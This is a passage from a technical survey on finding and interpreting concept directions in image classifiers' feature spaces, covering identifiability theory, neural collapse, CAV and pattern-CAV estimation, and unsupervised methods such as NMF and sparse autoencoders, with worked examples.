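4. The right-hand side is linear in $z$. The left-hand sides, taken over all pairs, determine the part of $h(x)$ in the score-relevant subspace, so that part must be linear in $z$ as well.

Written out, with both sets of class weights shifted to average zero, the result is

$$h(x)=Az+\nu(z),\qquad WA=W^*$$

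The remainder $\nu(z)$ is the part of the features in directions that the heads do not use, which, as noted earlier, can vary arbitrarily.

The second equation, $WA=W^*$, determines how concept directions affect class scores. Column $a_i$ of $A$ is the direction in which the score-relevant features move when factor $i$ increases by one unit. Moving the features by $a_i$ changes the score of class $c$ by $w_c\cdot a_i=w^*_{c,i}$, the true weight of the factor as evidence for the class. This inner product stays the same under any change of coordinates. The theory does not determine $a_i$ itself, its length or its angle to other directions.

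The proof transfers linearity from the labels to the features, and it relies mainly on the assumption that the true log-odds are linear in $z$. That assumption may not hold if, for example, an animal is most likely to be a horse at a shoulder height of 1.6 metres and less likely the further it is from that height in either direction. The log-odds might then contain the square of the height, which would make them linear in height and its square together but not in height alone. The best features could therefore trace a curve as the animal grows.

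One can always satisfy the assumption by defining the "factors" as the log-odds themselves. The theorem then holds for almost any classification problem, but gives no information about human concepts such as stripes. It is informative about those concepts only if the labels depend on them in a roughly linear way, which has to be tested separately for each concept.

### How many features are enough

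Step 2 required "enough" features. If the encoder has $m$ features, the result above requires $m\ge n'$, where $n'$ is Zhou and Klindt's notation for the rank of the centred matrix $W^*$. This rank is the number of independent combinations of factors that the true class probabilities depend on.

They prove that with fewer features than that, the best encoder is non-linear, apart from special cases. A linear encoder with too few outputs has to map some combinations of factors to zero, so pictures that differ only in those combinations get the same probabilities. A non-linear encoder can distinguish at least some of these pictures and so reduce the loss.

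They tested the threshold with $n'=8$ and 64 classes, comparing a linear encoder with a small neural network at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 features. Below 8 features, the neural network matched the true probabilities better in every case. At 8 and 10, both matched them almost perfectly. The encoders received the factors directly rather than as pixels, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network can undo a complicated $G$.

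For a classifier with 1,000 classes, $n'$ is at most 999. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so it is always above the threshold, even though it has too few classes for the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. The two conditions differ because the older theorem fixes the whole feature vector, while the newer one allows a free remainder. ViT-B/16 has 768 features and would fall below the threshold if the ImageNet labels depended on more than 768 independent combinations, but nobody knows whether they do.

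### From mixtures to single factors

Even when the features are linear in the factors, each feature may mix stripes, size and grass in any proportions. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of extra conditions under which each feature corresponds to a single factor.

One set of conditions requires non-negative features. The classes give rise to the factors, which are also non-negative. Within each class, the factors are independent and follow exponential distributions. The classes must be equally common, and the factors must have the same entropy in each class. The number of features must equal both the number of factors and $n'$. Among all encoders with the lowest loss and a fixed amount of variation within classes, training must find the one whose features have the smallest average squared length, or energy. Each feature then equals one factor times a positive constant.

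For example, take two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, that are each exponential with mean and variance 1 within a class. If each feature copies one factor, the features have a total variance of 2 and squared means of 1 and 1, so the energy is 4. If the features are instead the mixtures $0.8z_1+0.6z_2$ and $0.6z_1+0.8z_2$, the total variance is still 2, but both means rise to 1.4 and the energy becomes $2+1.96+1.96=5.92$. Changing the first feature to $0.8z_1-0.6z_2$ makes the mixture a rotation and lowers the energy to 4, but that feature is sometimes negative. Of the three versions, only the unmixed one has both nonnegative features and an energy of 4.

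Zhou and Klindt ran simulations with five factors and 100 classes, matched each feature to a factor, and averaged the correlations. Without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, only 3 of 10 runs reached an average correlation of 0.90 within a million training steps. With the strongest decay they tried, all 10 did, in a median of 133,500 steps.

They then broke the assumptions one at a time, starting from a configuration that scored 0.994:

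| Change | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| none | 0.994 |
| linear output in place of ReLU | 0.968 |
| moderately dependent factors | 0.968 |
| no weight decay | 0.829 |
| 10% of factor signs flipped | 0.770 |
| log-normal factors in place of exponential | 0.668 |
| 50% of factor signs flipped | 0.049 |

Removing the ReLU did little harm, although the proof relies on non-negative features. However, the result did not hold when factors could take either sign. Many properties naturally do, such as the direction an animal leans.

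ResNet-50 has non-negative features, and its training recipe includes weight decay. But the theorem also requires exactly as many features as score-relevant dimensions, and ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, more than twice the largest possible number of such dimensions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a single unit of ResNet-50 represents a single factor.

The other set of conditions uses sparsity, meaning that at most $k$ factors are present in any picture. The labels may then depend on fewer combinations than there are factors, as long as no two sparse lists of factors give the same combinations. Suppose the features move along $(1,0)$ for stripes, $(0,1)$ for hooves and $(1,1)$ for grass. The features $(2,2)$ must mean two units of grass if only one factor can be present at a time, but they could also mean two units each of stripes and hooves if two can be present.

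Under these conditions the true factors are the only sparse explanation of the features. With 16 factors and 8 features, Zhou and Klindt found that an ordinary linear decoder recovered about half of the variation in the factors, while a decoder that looked for sparse solutions recovered nearly all of it. A method that learned the directions without seeing the factors reached an average correlation of about 0.86 when one factor was present at a time, and did markedly worse with two or three. So a factor can move the features along a definite direction even when no linear probe can recover it exactly.

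### Tests with known factors

Reizinger and colleagues tested their theorem by drawing factors from their own model, passing them through a random neural network and training a classifier on the result. They measured how much of the variation in the true factors a linear map could recover from the features. With 100 classes and $\kappa=10$, the map recovered 99.8% for 5 factors. Recovery fell to 97.2% with 10 factors and 82.1% with 20. Replacing the assumed distribution with a normal one made little difference (99.6%), but a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, lowered recovery to 85.4%.

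Recovery was also almost as good when they replaced up to 80% of the labels with random ones. They say this is because the best logits stay the same under such noise, but the noise does change them. If there are two classes and half of the labels are random, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.7, and the odds fall from 9 to about 2.3. The log-odds are then no longer linear in the factors, so the experiment suggests that approximate recovery is possible even when the central assumption is violated to some degree.

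For pictures, they used DisLib, a group of datasets whose images show simple objects with known position, size and camera angle. They trained networks to name the object's category, then fitted linear decoders for the other factors. The table gives the correlation between decoded and true values for some of these:

| Dataset | Factor | From pixels | From ResNet-18 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | size | 0.62 | 0.92 |
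| dSprites | horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D | size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D | viewing angle | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| MPI 3D, real photographs | horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| MPI 3D, real photographs | vertical position | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| smallNORB | camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.79 |

These correlations are high, but they are poor evidence for the theorem. dSprites has three shapes, and each appears equally often at every size and position, so knowing the size or position doesn't help to predict the label. With three classes, the score-relevant subspace has at most two dimensions. The network's features still contain size and both coordinates of position, but this information belongs to the unconstrained remainder, about which the theorem makes no prediction. The design of the network may explain more of the result than the loss does. A comparison with untrained networks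 would help to test this, but Reizinger and colleagues did not report one for these datasets.

They did include untrained networks in their test on ImageNet-X, a set of ImageNet photographs that people annotated for properties such as texture, shape and brightness. They fitted linear classifiers for 17 properties on the features of a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, balancing the examples so that guessing would be right half of the time. The classifiers predicted most properties significantly better than chance. Classifiers fitted on untrained networks or on the pixels could also predict "darker" and "brighter". This is the most realistic of the three tests, but beating 50% is a weak requirement. With enough pictures, a classifier that is right 60% of the time would pass and still be nearly useless as a measure of the property.

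Zhou and Klindt looked for indirect evidence that units in real networks isolate single factors. If two networks have each isolated the same factor in one unit, those two units should respond alike. They compared VGG-19, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 in all twelve ordered pairs. In every pair, units that scored higher on an automatic measure of interpretability tended to have a closer match in the other network. The theory predicts this, but so do other explanations. DINOv2 learned without class labels, so a head trained on the same classes cannot explain why its units resemble those of the other networks.

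### Neural collapse

A separate line of work seems to point the other way. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies all its training pictures correctly. They found the same pattern in several kinds of network on seven image datasets, including ImageNet:

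- The features of all training pictures in a class draw together around the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with $K$ classes the cosine between any two is $-1/(K-1)$.
- Each weight vector lines up with the average of its class.
- The classifier comes to choose the class whose average is nearest.

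The shape of the loss explains the first of these. For fixed linear heads, the loss on a picture of a given class is a convex function of its features, so the loss at the average of two feature vectors is never higher than the average of their two losses. Suppose that two zebra pictures have the features $(1.5,1)$ and $(2.5,0)$ in the running example. The classifier gives them zebra probabilities of 0.86 and 0.50, so their losses are 0.15 and 0.69, which average 0.42. If the encoder sent both pictures to the midpoint, $(2,0.5)$, the probability would be 0.73 and the loss 0.32 for each.

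The same step would be a mistake under the assumptions of the identifiability theorems. Under those assumptions, a picture like the second one is a zebra half of the time and a tiger the other half, and the encoder has to keep it apart from the first to get both probabilities right. In a real training set, each picture usually appears with one label, which the loss treats as certain. Training then lowers the loss by pushing the probability of each picture's label as close to 1 as possible, and differences between pictures of the same class don't help with this. If the labels were certain, the true log-odds would be infinite and no finite features could match them, so the loss would not have the minimum that the theorems are about. Zhou and Klindt also rule out collapse in their theorem on single factors by fixing the variation within classes at a positive value.

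If collapse were complete, every training picture of a zebra would have the same features, so no probe could use them to determine whether the zebra stood on grass or faced left. But a linear probe could find any concept that is constant within each class, because a linear function with a constant term can take any chosen values at 1,000 class averages arranged in this way, just as it can at the three corners of a triangle. The probe could perfectly separate the striped animals from the other classes, but it could also separate the classes whose English names begin with a vowel. Its success on stripes would therefore show only that the network had learned the classes.

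Real classifiers stop well short of complete collapse. The weight vectors of related ImageNet classes have weakly positive cosines, which complete collapse would rule out. Methods that study one class at a time also find several directions of variation within it. New pictures scatter more than training pictures, and people mostly want explanations of new pictures.

A simulation by Reizinger and colleagues suggests how the two accounts fit together. When they raised $\kappa$ from 10 to 50, which packed each class's pictures much closer together, recovery of the factors fell from 99.7% to 65.5%, although the theorem covers both settings. They suggest that when classes are this compact, coarse features already classify almost perfectly, leaving too weak a training signal to recover the finer differences. In a related experiment, larger batches of training pictures, which make that signal less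 noisy, improved recovery. In practice, then, concepts that vary within a class are the first to be recovered poorly, even where the theorem guarantees their recovery.

### Which concepts the theory covers

The guarantee covers concepts on which the labels depend. The labels do not depend on a factor if changing it while holding the others fixed leaves all the true class probabilities the same. That factor's column in the centred matrix $W^*$ is then zero, so the factor does not affect $Az$, and the encoder may keep it in the remainder, encode it nonlinearly or discard it. For example, the loss does not reward an animal classifier for encoding the colour of the sky if that colour adds no information about the label beyond what the animal itself provides.

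The labels can also depend only on a combination of two factors. Suppose that stripes and contrast affect the class probabilities only through their sum. The features then have to contain the sum, but a picture with two units of stripes and one of contrast may have the same features as one with the amounts reversed. Someone looking for a "stripes" direction might therefore find one that represents the sum.

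The features that predict a label may include ones that people would not want a classifier to use. If most photographs of zebras show grass and most photographs of tigers don't, grass is evidence about the label, and $W^*$ gives it a weight just as it does for stripes. The best encoder must represent that evidence linearly too. Training with linear heads favours whatever helps to predict the labels in the data, including backgrounds and patterns in how the photographs were taken, and we cannot tell from the weights alone which of these a given direction follows.

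## Finding a concept direction from labelled examples

To find out which concept a direction corresponds to, we need images labelled by whether the concept is present. The usual methods compute a vector from two sets of these images, one with the concept and one without. These methods don't all produce the same vector, and the differences can be large enough to reverse a concept's apparent effect on a class score.

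### The CAV procedure

Kim and colleagues define the concept activation vector (CAV) as the normal to a linear probe's boundary that points towards the concept pictures. The other pictures are usually a random sample of the training data. Several kinds of probe work. Logistic regression models the probability of the concept as $\sigma(v\cdot h(x)+b)$, where $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, and fits $v$ and $b$ to make the recorded labels as likely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression treats the labels as numbers and fits them by least squares with a similar penalty. According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026), the original software defaults to a linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary with a wide margin on both sides.

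A simpler method needs no probe. If $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average feature vectors of the pictures with and without the concept, the difference of means is

$$v=m_+-m_-$$

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, arrive at the same vector by turning the regression around. A probe predicts the label from the features, whereas their pattern-CAV predicts the features from the label $t$. It minimises the sum of $\lVert h(x_i)-t_iv-b\rVert^2$ over all pictures, where $b$ is now a vector. Each feature then has its own one-variable regression, with the solution

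$$v=\frac{\operatorname{cov}[h(x),t]}{\operatorname{var}[t]}$$

Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and a share $p$ of the pictures shows the concept. The covariance is then $p(1-p)(m_+-m_-)$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the pattern-CAV equals the difference of means. The two differ only when the labels are graded, for instance by how much of the picture the stripes cover. A third variant, FastCAV, subtracts the average of all the pictures from $m_+$. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives a shorter vector in the same direction. With yes-or-no labels, the choice is therefore between a probe's normal and the difference of means.

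### Why one concept needs two directions

From here on, let $x$ stand for the feature vector itself instead of the picture. Doumanoglou and colleagues use a model in which a feature vector is the sum of a part due to the concept and a part due to something else, called the distractor:

$$x=\alpha s+\beta d$$

Here $\alpha$ is the amount of the concept, and the writing direction $s$ is the direction in which the features move when that amount changes. To recover $\alpha$ from $x$, we need a different vector, the reading direction $w$, with $w\cdot s=1$ and $w\cdot d=0$. Then $w\cdot x=\alpha$ for any $\beta$.

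Suppose the concept is stripes, with $s=(1,0)$, and the distractor is bright light, with $d=(1,1)$. The first feature then responds to both, and the second only to light. The two conditions on $w$ give $w=(1,-1)$, which measures stripes by subtracting the second feature from the first.

| Picture | Stripes $\alpha$ | Light $\beta$ | Features $x$ | $w\cdot x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $(0,0)$ | 0 |
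| 2 | 0 | 2 | $(2,2)$ | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | $(1,0)$ | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | $(3,2)$ | 1 |

An SVM trained on these four pictures finds the normal $(1,-1)$ and separates them perfectly. The difference of means is $(2,1)-(1,1)=(1,0)$, the writing direction. This direction is a poor detector because the first feature is 0 and 2 without stripes and 1 and 3 with them, so no threshold separates the two groups.

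Suppose the class "lamp" has the weight vector $(0,1)$. Its score depends only on light, so adding stripes to a picture changes the score by $(0,1)\cdot(1,0)=0$. But the score's derivative along the probe's normal is $(0,1)\cdot(1,-1)=-1$. Someone who used the normal as the concept direction would report that stripes count against "lamp". The probe gives the second feature a negative weight to cancel the light, not because stripes reduce that feature.

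The result also depends on which distractor the pictures happen to contain:

| Distractor $d$ | Reading direction | Derivative of "lamp" along it | Effect of adding stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $(1,-1)$ | −1 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(-1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | 1 | 0 |

Pahde and colleagues showed this in a similar two-dimensional experiment. They rotated the distractor and used a classifier that ignored the concept. The classifier's derivative along the pattern stayed at zero, while its derivative along an SVM's normal changed with the distractor's angle.

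Rescaling the features causes another problem. The difference of means rescales with them, as any step in feature space does. An unpenalised probe's weights scale inversely, as class weights do, to keep the scores the same. If we multiply the second feature by 10, the lamp head becomes $(0,\,0.1)$ and the reading direction $(1,\,-0.1)$. The classifier's outputs stay the same, but the derivative along the normal shrinks from −1 to −0.01. This inverse scaling is correct for a reading direction, and the mistake is using a reading direction as a step. Pahde and colleagues, who prove the scaling for logistic regression, count it as a failure of probes.

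The penalty on a ridge probe's weights also changes the direction of its normal. If the fit minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$, the normal for the four pictures is proportional to $(1+\lambda,\,-1)$. Without a penalty, the normal is the reading direction, 45° from the writing direction. Its angle to the writing direction falls to 27° at $\lambda=1$ and 6° at $\lambda=9$. Schnoor and colleagues show that with equally large sets of pictures, ridge regression with a large penalty approaches the difference of means. Two people using the same pictures and the same kind of probe can therefore get quite different directions because of a setting that few would think to report.

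Some tasks need both directions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a method, P-ClArC, that removes an unwanted concept from the features. It takes a single unit vector and replaces the component of $x$ along it with that of the average picture without the concept, here $(1,1)$. Picture 4 has the features $(3,2)$ and should become $(2,2)$, the same light without stripes. With the writing direction as the single vector, P-ClArC gives $(1,2)$, and with the probe's normal it gives $(2.5,\,2.5)$. We get the right answer by reading the amount along one direction and subtracting it along the other:

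$$x-s\,\big(w\cdot(x-m_-)\big)=(3,2)-1\cdot(1,0)=(2,2)$$

Delzer and Bender note that P-ClArC is safe for clean images only if the concept is roughly orthogonal to the features the classifier should use. If the concept is orthogonal to everything else the features encode, the same vector can be used both to measure the concept and to add or remove it.

### Estimating the writing direction

Sometimes we have a reading direction but no labels for the amounts. Haufe and colleagues published a formula for this case in 2014, in work on brain scans. With $z=w\cdot x$ as the reading, it estimates the writing direction as

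$$\hat s=\frac{\operatorname{cov}[x,z]}{\operatorname{var}[z]}$$

If $w$ is correct, then $z=\alpha$. Substituting $x=\alpha s+\beta d$ gives

$$\hat s=\frac{\operatorname{var}[\alpha]\,s+\operatorname{cov}[\alpha,\beta]\,d}{\operatorname{var}[\alpha]}=s+\frac{\operatorname{cov}[\alpha,\beta]}{\operatorname{var}[\alpha]}\,d$$

If the concept and the distractor are uncorrelated, the second term is zero and the estimate is exact. Otherwise, the estimate also includes $d$ multiplied by the average change in $\beta$ per unit of $\alpha$.

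Suppose $\beta=2$ and we have eight pictures, four with stripes and four without. Three of the striped pictures are bright, and so is one of the others. The average light is then 1.5 with stripes and 0.5 without, so the extra term is $1\cdot d$ and the estimate is $(1,0)+(1,1)=(2,1)$. Its effect on the lamp score is 1. The probe's normal is still $(1,-1)$, which has an effect of −1. The correct effect is 0, so the two methods err in opposite directions.

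A faulty reading direction distorts the result even without any correlation. With $w=(1,\,-0.5)$, the reading for the original four pictures is $\alpha+0.5\beta$, and the formula returns $(1.5,\,1)$. Probes do learn such vectors. Pahde and colleagues derive the best normal for a distractor at 45° with variance 1, plus independent noise in both features. If the noise has variance 0.5, that normal is proportional to $(1,\,-0.5)$, because fully cancelling the distractor would add too much noise from the second feature. When labels are available, using them in the formula in place of $z$ is better, as the pattern-CAV does. Doumanoglou and colleagues work without labels, so they have to learn both directions together.

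### Probe normals against patterns

To compare the two kinds of direction in real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts whose writing direction they could measure. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the images in one class of a collection of children's hand X-rays. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, defining each class by a single part, such as a wing or beak, and choosing the other parts at random. For each picture they made versions with and without the concept, and took the difference between the two feature vectors as the true direction.

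In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 and for all three collections, the pattern had a higher cosine with the true directions than the SVM's normal. The SVM, however, was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the features before fitting the probe improved its alignment, but the pattern remained better aligned. In an artificial test with 1,024 dimensions, a rotated distractor and 100 further distractors, the pattern also stayed close to the true direction, while the SVM's normal did not.

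This is good evidence that the two methods estimate different things, but the test favours patterns. The true directions are differences between pictures with and without the concept, and a difference of means is an average of such differences if the two sets are otherwise alike. Within the melanoma class, little else should differ between the two sets, because the researchers added the timestamps themselves. When a concept occurs naturally, pictures with and without it may also differ in other ways.

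A further test used TCAV scores. Each bird class depends on one part, so its TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern's scores, unlike the probes', were as far from 0.5 as possible. For ResNet18, every method had a perfect result, which the researchers attributed to poorly localised concepts. But if they took the features after the last block, the heads were linear and every score had to be 0 or 1, which may be a simpler explanation. The measure also ignores whether a score is above or below 0.5, so a direction would pass even if a wing counted against its own class along it.

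The most practical test was an attempt to make networks stop using the timestamps. The method, RR-ClArC, continues training with an added penalty on the squared derivative of the output along the concept direction. If the direction is wrong, the penalty suppresses the wrong thing. The table shows accuracy on skin photographs after the researchers had put a timestamp on every one:

| Network | No correction | SVM | Logistic regression | Pattern |
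|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gain over the probes was very large for VGG16 and small for the other networks, and it was statistically significant only for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. On photographs with sticking plasters, an artefact already present in the original collection, the choice of method hardly changed accuracy for any network, though some networks had little to correct. Pahde and colleagues recommend probes for tasks that only require detecting a concept.

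### How much the direction varies

Repeating the procedure with different random pictures gives a somewhat different vector. To study this variation, Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept pictures fixed and drew $N$ new random pictures for each fit. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a logistic-regression CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$ once $N$ is large, and found similar results for SVMs and differences of means. In their experiments, $N$ ranged from 10 to 300, with 50 fits for each value. The trend held for concepts such as "striped" and "dotted" in ResNet-50 and for several other networks, including CLIP. In the comparison they show, on tabular data, the difference of means varied least for a given computing time.

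The $1/N$ rule covers only half of the problem, because the concept pictures are a sample too. Schnoor and colleagues give the full covariance of the difference of means, where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariances of the features within the two sets and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of pictures:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+}+\frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-}$$

Adding random pictures shrinks only the second term. If features vary equally in both sets and there are ten times as many random pictures as concept pictures, adding more random pictures can remove at most 9% of the remaining variance. A concept in the Broden collection has about 50 examples on average, so beyond roughly 500 random pictures, finding new pictures of the concept is more useful.

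The formula also gives a rough idea of how far the estimate points from the expected direction $\delta=\mu_+-\mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages over all possible pictures of each kind:

$$\cos\theta\approx\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+/n_++\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-/n_-}}$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, is the sum of the variances of all the features. Suppose that each of ResNet-50's 2,048 features has a variance of 1 within each set and that the two averages lie 5 units apart:

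| Concept pictures | Other pictures | Approximate cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.60 |
| 50 | unlimited | 0.62 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.87 |
| 700 | 700 | 0.90 |

The variance and the distance are invented, so anyone using the formula should measure both. Still, the table shows why a few dozen pictures may be too few when there are many features. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how closely a direction matches $\delta$. If the noise is independent and normally distributed and the threshold is in the right place, the direction from 50 pictures of each kind classifies about 89% of new pictures correctly, although its cosine with $\delta$ is only 0.48.

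Probes have an additional problem when there are more dimensions than examples. A hyperplane can almost always separate sixty feature vectors in 2,048 dimensions perfectly, however we assign the labels, so perfect accuracy on the training pictures doesn't show that the probe has found the concept. Infinitely many hyperplanes separate the vectors, and the penalty or the fitting procedure determines which one we get. With the usual penalty on squared weights, the normal is a weighted sum of the sixty vectors and has no component in the 1,988 or more dimensions orthogonal to them. Schnoor and colleagues' theory for ridge regression assumes more examples than dimensions, so it doesn't formally cover this common case. Their covariance formula for the difference of means holds for any number of examples.

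### How many pictures and how many fits

Far fewer pictures are enough if we only want to know a concept's effect on one class score. With a linear head, the effect of the difference of means is

$$w_c\cdot(m_+-m_-)=\bar s_c^{\,+}-\bar s_c^{\,-}$$

where $\bar s_c^{\,+}$ and $\bar s_c^{\,-}$ are the average logits of class $c$ over the two sets. The constant $b_c$ cancels. We can therefore compute the effect without looking at the features at all, and its uncertainty depends on how much the logit varies, not on the number of dimensions. If 50 striped pictures have an average zebra logit of 3, 500 others have an average of 0, and the standard deviation is 4 in both sets, the effect is 3 with a standard error of $\sqrt{16/50+16/500}\approx0.6$. Fifty concept pictures are plenty for that conclusion. For steering or erasing, where every component of the vector matters, the table above suggests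 hundreds.

The identity holds only if we don't rescale the vector. Scaling a noisy estimate to length 1 understates the effect, because noise makes the vector longer without adding to its expected effect on the score.

TCAV scores need a different approach because they depend only on the signs of derivatives. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of these scores often stops falling as $N$ grows. They attribute this to pictures whose derivative is close to zero, since a tiny change in the vector can flip the derivative's sign. Averaging the scores of $s$ independent fits divides the variance by $s$, so they recommend splitting a fixed stock of random pictures, such as 2,000, into several smaller sets and fitting one vector to each. A score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error of the average is at most 0.1 with 25 fits and 0.05 with 100. For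 the direction itself, they recommend one difference of means over as many random pictures as possible.

Repeated fits can create false confidence if they all use the same concept pictures. Suppose that stripes have no effect on a class with a linear head. A set of 50 striped pictures will still, by chance, have an average logit slightly above or below the true average, and that error enters every fit. With 500 random pictures per fit, the typical error from the concept pictures is about three times the error from the random pictures. Most or all of the fits will then give the effect the same sign, so the TCAV scores will be nearly all 0 or nearly all 1, and the effect may be significant in a t-test that treats the fits as independent. We can avoid this by also redrawing the concept pictures for each fit, for instance by sampling them with replacement.

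### Choosing the pictures without the concept

Adding more pictures does not correct a badly chosen comparison set. As the number of pictures grows, the difference of means tends towards $\mu_+-\mu_-$, which depends as much on the pictures without the concept as on those with it. In our example, the striped pictures have average features $(2,1)$. If the unstriped pictures have the same mixture of lighting, the direction is $(1,0)$. If they are all dark, with features $(0,0)$, the direction is $(2,1)$, and stripes seem to count towards "lamp".

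Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of non-concept pictures "rather arbitrary" and built an attack to show how much TCAV scores might depend on it. For a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, they searched for a concept vector that would push the derivatives for three classes towards signs chosen in advance. They could shift the distributions of the derivatives, which also shifted the TCAV scores. Because the attack operates on vectors inside the network, it is a worst case and doesn't establish that anyone could do the same by selecting real photographs.

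Matching the two sets is the obvious remedy. When the concept is an artefact that tends to accompany one class, Delzer and Bender advise taking both sets from that class, because otherwise the direction mixes the artefact with the class's own properties. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic segmentation to cut concepts out of pictures and compares the pieces with pieces that show other concepts, which removes most of the background.

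Another approach corrects the directions afterwards. Beards and neckties often appear together in photographs of celebrities, so their CAVs come out similar. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adds a penalty that pushes the CAVs of different concepts towards right angles, and reports that users can then add or remove one concept without affecting the other. But as we saw, training doesn't determine the angles between directions in feature space, so the true writing directions may not be at right angles. In our example stripes and light are 45° apart, and forcing them to 90° would make at least one of them wrong.

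Examples with and without a concept can't be matched within a class when every member of the class has the concept. Hardly any photographs show zebras without stripes, so a stripes direction for zebras has to come from images of other striped things, or from zebra photographs edited to remove only the stripes.

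## Finding concept directions without labels, and naming them

Labelled examples limit the search to concepts that somebody thought to collect pictures of, and a classifier may rely on others. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) describes a ResNet-50 that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, probably because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. Few people would have thought to collect examples of "darkness" to explain that class. Unsupervised methods search the features for directions first and name them afterwards. But many dictionaries fit the same features equally well, so every such method must assume something about what concepts are like.

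### Four methods, one equation

Let each row of a matrix $A$ be the feature vector of one picture, each column of $V$ a concept direction, and each row of $U$ the amounts of the concepts in one picture. A concept dictionary for all the pictures at once is then

$$A\approx UV^{\top}$$

Fel and colleagues showed that the best-known methods all minimise the squared error of this approximation and differ only in the constraints they put on $U$ and $V$.

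A small example shows how much the constraints matter. Suppose that stripes move the features along $(2,1)$ and grass moves them along $(1,2)$. One picture has only stripes, $(2,1)$, one has only grass, $(1,2)$, and one has both, $(3,3)$. If we ask each method for two directions, we get:

| Method | Constraint | Assumption about concepts | Directions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | each row of $U$ is a single 1 and otherwise 0 | a picture shows one concept, in a fixed amount | $(1.5,1.5)$ and $(3,3)$ |
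| principal component analysis (PCA) | $V^{\top}V=I$ | concept directions are orthogonal | $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, scaled to length 1 |
| non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | $U\ge0$, $V\ge0$ | concepts add to the features and never subtract | $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, but also $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ |
| sparse autoencoder | a neural network computes $U$, and few amounts are non-zero | a picture shows few concepts | $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ |

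K-means puts the two single-concept pictures in one cluster, so both of its directions are the same blend of stripes and grass. PCA returns "stripes plus grass" and "stripes minus grass". NMF can find the true pair of directions, but it can also return any other two non-negative directions that enclose the data, because they too reproduce it exactly. The sparse autoencoder favors the true pair, provided its amounts can't be negative, because that pair needs only four non-zero amounts for the three pictures, while $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ need six.

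Sparsity can also mislead. If we allow a third direction, the sparsest dictionary has a separate direction, $(3,3)$, for the picture that contains both concepts, and needs only three non-zero amounts. A large sparse dictionary can therefore contain a direction for "stripes on grass" that competes with the directions for stripes and grass.

Published methods combine these constraints with different ways of preparing the pictures. ACE cuts the pictures of one class into segments, runs k-means on the segments' features and uses the cluster centres as concept directions. ICE and CRAFT use NMF. CRAFT applies it to cropped pictures and can split a concept into sub-concepts by repeating the factorisation. NMF requires non-negative features, so it suits ResNet-50 but not EfficientNet, whose activation function can output negative values.

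### The comparison of 2023

Fel and colleagues compared three of the four methods on the last layer of several networks, one ImageNet class at a time. For ResNet-50 they found:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of zero amounts | Instability | Distance to the real distribution | Distance to the nearest real features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
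| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

To measure instability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 pictures, matched the directions between subsets and compared their angles. The last two columns show whether the reconstructed features resemble real ones. K-means scores well in the last column because it replaces every feature vector with a cluster centre, whereas PCA can produce negative values that no ReLU would output.

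Fel and colleagues recommended NMF as the best compromise, and much later work has followed them. However, the stability column is biased towards k-means and NMF. The directions these methods find have no negative entries, so even two unrelated ones have a fairly high cosine, about 0.64 if the entries are the absolute values of independent normal variables. Two unrelated PCA directions have a cosine near zero. Part of PCA's instability is still real, because two components that explain almost equal variance can rotate into each other when the pictures change slightly.

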